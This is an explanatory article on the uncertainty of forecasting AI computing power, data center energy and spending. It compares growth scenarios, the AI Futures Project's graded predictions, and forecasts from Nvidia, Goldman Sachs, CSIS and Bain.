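| End of year | 2.2-fold growth | 1.6-fold growth | Ratio |
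|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 66 GW | 66 GW | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 145 GW | 106 GW | 1.4 |
| 2028 | 319 GW | 169 GW | 1.9 |
| 2029 | 703 GW | 270 GW | 2.6 |

Yearly growth factors of 2.2 and 1.6 give results that differ by a factor of (2.2 ÷ 1.6)³, or about 2.6, after three years. To be within a factor of 1.5 after three years, a forecaster has to get the yearly growth factor right to within about 14%. If the true growth is 2-fold a year, that means predicting between roughly 1.75-fold and 2.3-fold.

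Uncertainty also builds up when a forecast multiplies several quantities. Suppose the number of chips at the end of 2029 could be wrong by a factor of 1.3, and the number of agents each chip can run by a factor of 3. If both errors are in the same direction, the estimate of total agents is off by a factor of 3.9. If the errors are unrelated, they typically combine to a factor of about 3.1. Knowing the chip supply exactly would reduce that only to 3, so a better chip forecast would hardly improve the estimate of total agents.

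### What can anyone know three years ahead?

Factory output is the easiest quantity to forecast, because a factory that will add much to supply in three years is usually already under construction. Analysts can count its machines and estimate its output, though yields and product designs can still change.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) supports this. It found that computing power had grown mostly on schedule, while progress across all the group's quantitative predictions was about 65% of the expected pace. For example, the group had expected a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The group graded its own predictions, and the 65% depends on how it weighted the categories. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

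Algorithms are much harder to forecast than hardware. Dean expected computing power per dollar to improve about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.5-fold that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The price of using AI also depends on software and has been much more erratic. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that prices were falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, and warned that the fastest declines might not last. Over 18 months, a trend within that range of 40-fold a year would lower prices about 250-fold, while the later estimate of 13-fold a year would lower them about 47-fold. Part of that gap comes from the change in method.

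Demand can surprise even people who follow AI closely. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 predicted about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's own forecast was closer. It predicted that OpenAI would have $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. One of its graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

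Policy may be the hardest to forecast, since one government decision can suddenly open or close a market. Dean expected China to keep about 12% of the world's AI computing power through 2027. By the end of 2025 its share was about 5%, or 9% including smuggled chips, though Dean's figure also counted some chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Nvidia no longer tries to predict its revenue from AI computing products in China and assumes none in its sales forecast.

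Fan, Wilson and colleagues found that few projections of data center energy use go beyond five years, because the technology is so uncertain and researchers have no widely accepted method.

### Do sellers give higher forecasts?

Chip sellers have an obvious reason to predict strong demand, and banks earn money when companies borrow and invest. Yet their forecasts for 2027 don't differ from an independent one in the way this would suggest:

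| Forecaster | Interest | Growth expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2026), reporting Nvidia's forecast | Sells AI chips | 70% in its own sales, for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | Advises and finances companies | About 50% in AI investment worldwide |
| Dean, AI Futures Project | Doesn't sell chips or finance data centers | 67% in AI data center spending |

The Goldman Sachs figure comes from the bank's forecast that AI investment will rise from 0.9% to 1.3% of world output, assuming that output grows by about 5% in dollars. The three forecasters measure different things, so a gap of 20 percentage points between their figures is weak evidence that they disagree.

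Forecasts of AI's electricity demand in the United States differ far more. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, considers three scenarios, and the most aggressive adds about 84 gigawatts of demand by 2030. The consulting firm Bain, which sells advice to companies that invest in AI, expects 100 gigawatts in *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025). The AI Futures Project's revised forecast implies a US total of about 250 gigawatts, based on the 84% US share given in the Europe 2031 draft. The AI Futures Project has the highest figure and doesn't sell chips, but its members expect AI to transform the economy within years. That belief probably affects their forecast more than money affects Bain's.

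CSIS underestimated demand despite being independent. In its most aggressive scenario, total capital spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. Data center spending of all kinds was $565 billion in 2025 and should be around $1 trillion in 2026, so those two years may account for about two thirds of that total.

Sellers can also have an interest in forecasting too low. Nvidia's revenue beat the company's quarterly forecasts by 6% and 7%, well outside its stated margin of 2%. Investors punish a company that misses its own target, so a cautious forecast is safer. A longer forecast carries less immediate risk and can encourage customers to order early, which gives reason to trust Nvidia's 70% forecast less than its quarterly guidance.

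A forecaster's past results are more informative than its line of business, but few forecasters publish them. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, is an exception. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Those predictions cover all of AI and extend only about a year ahead.
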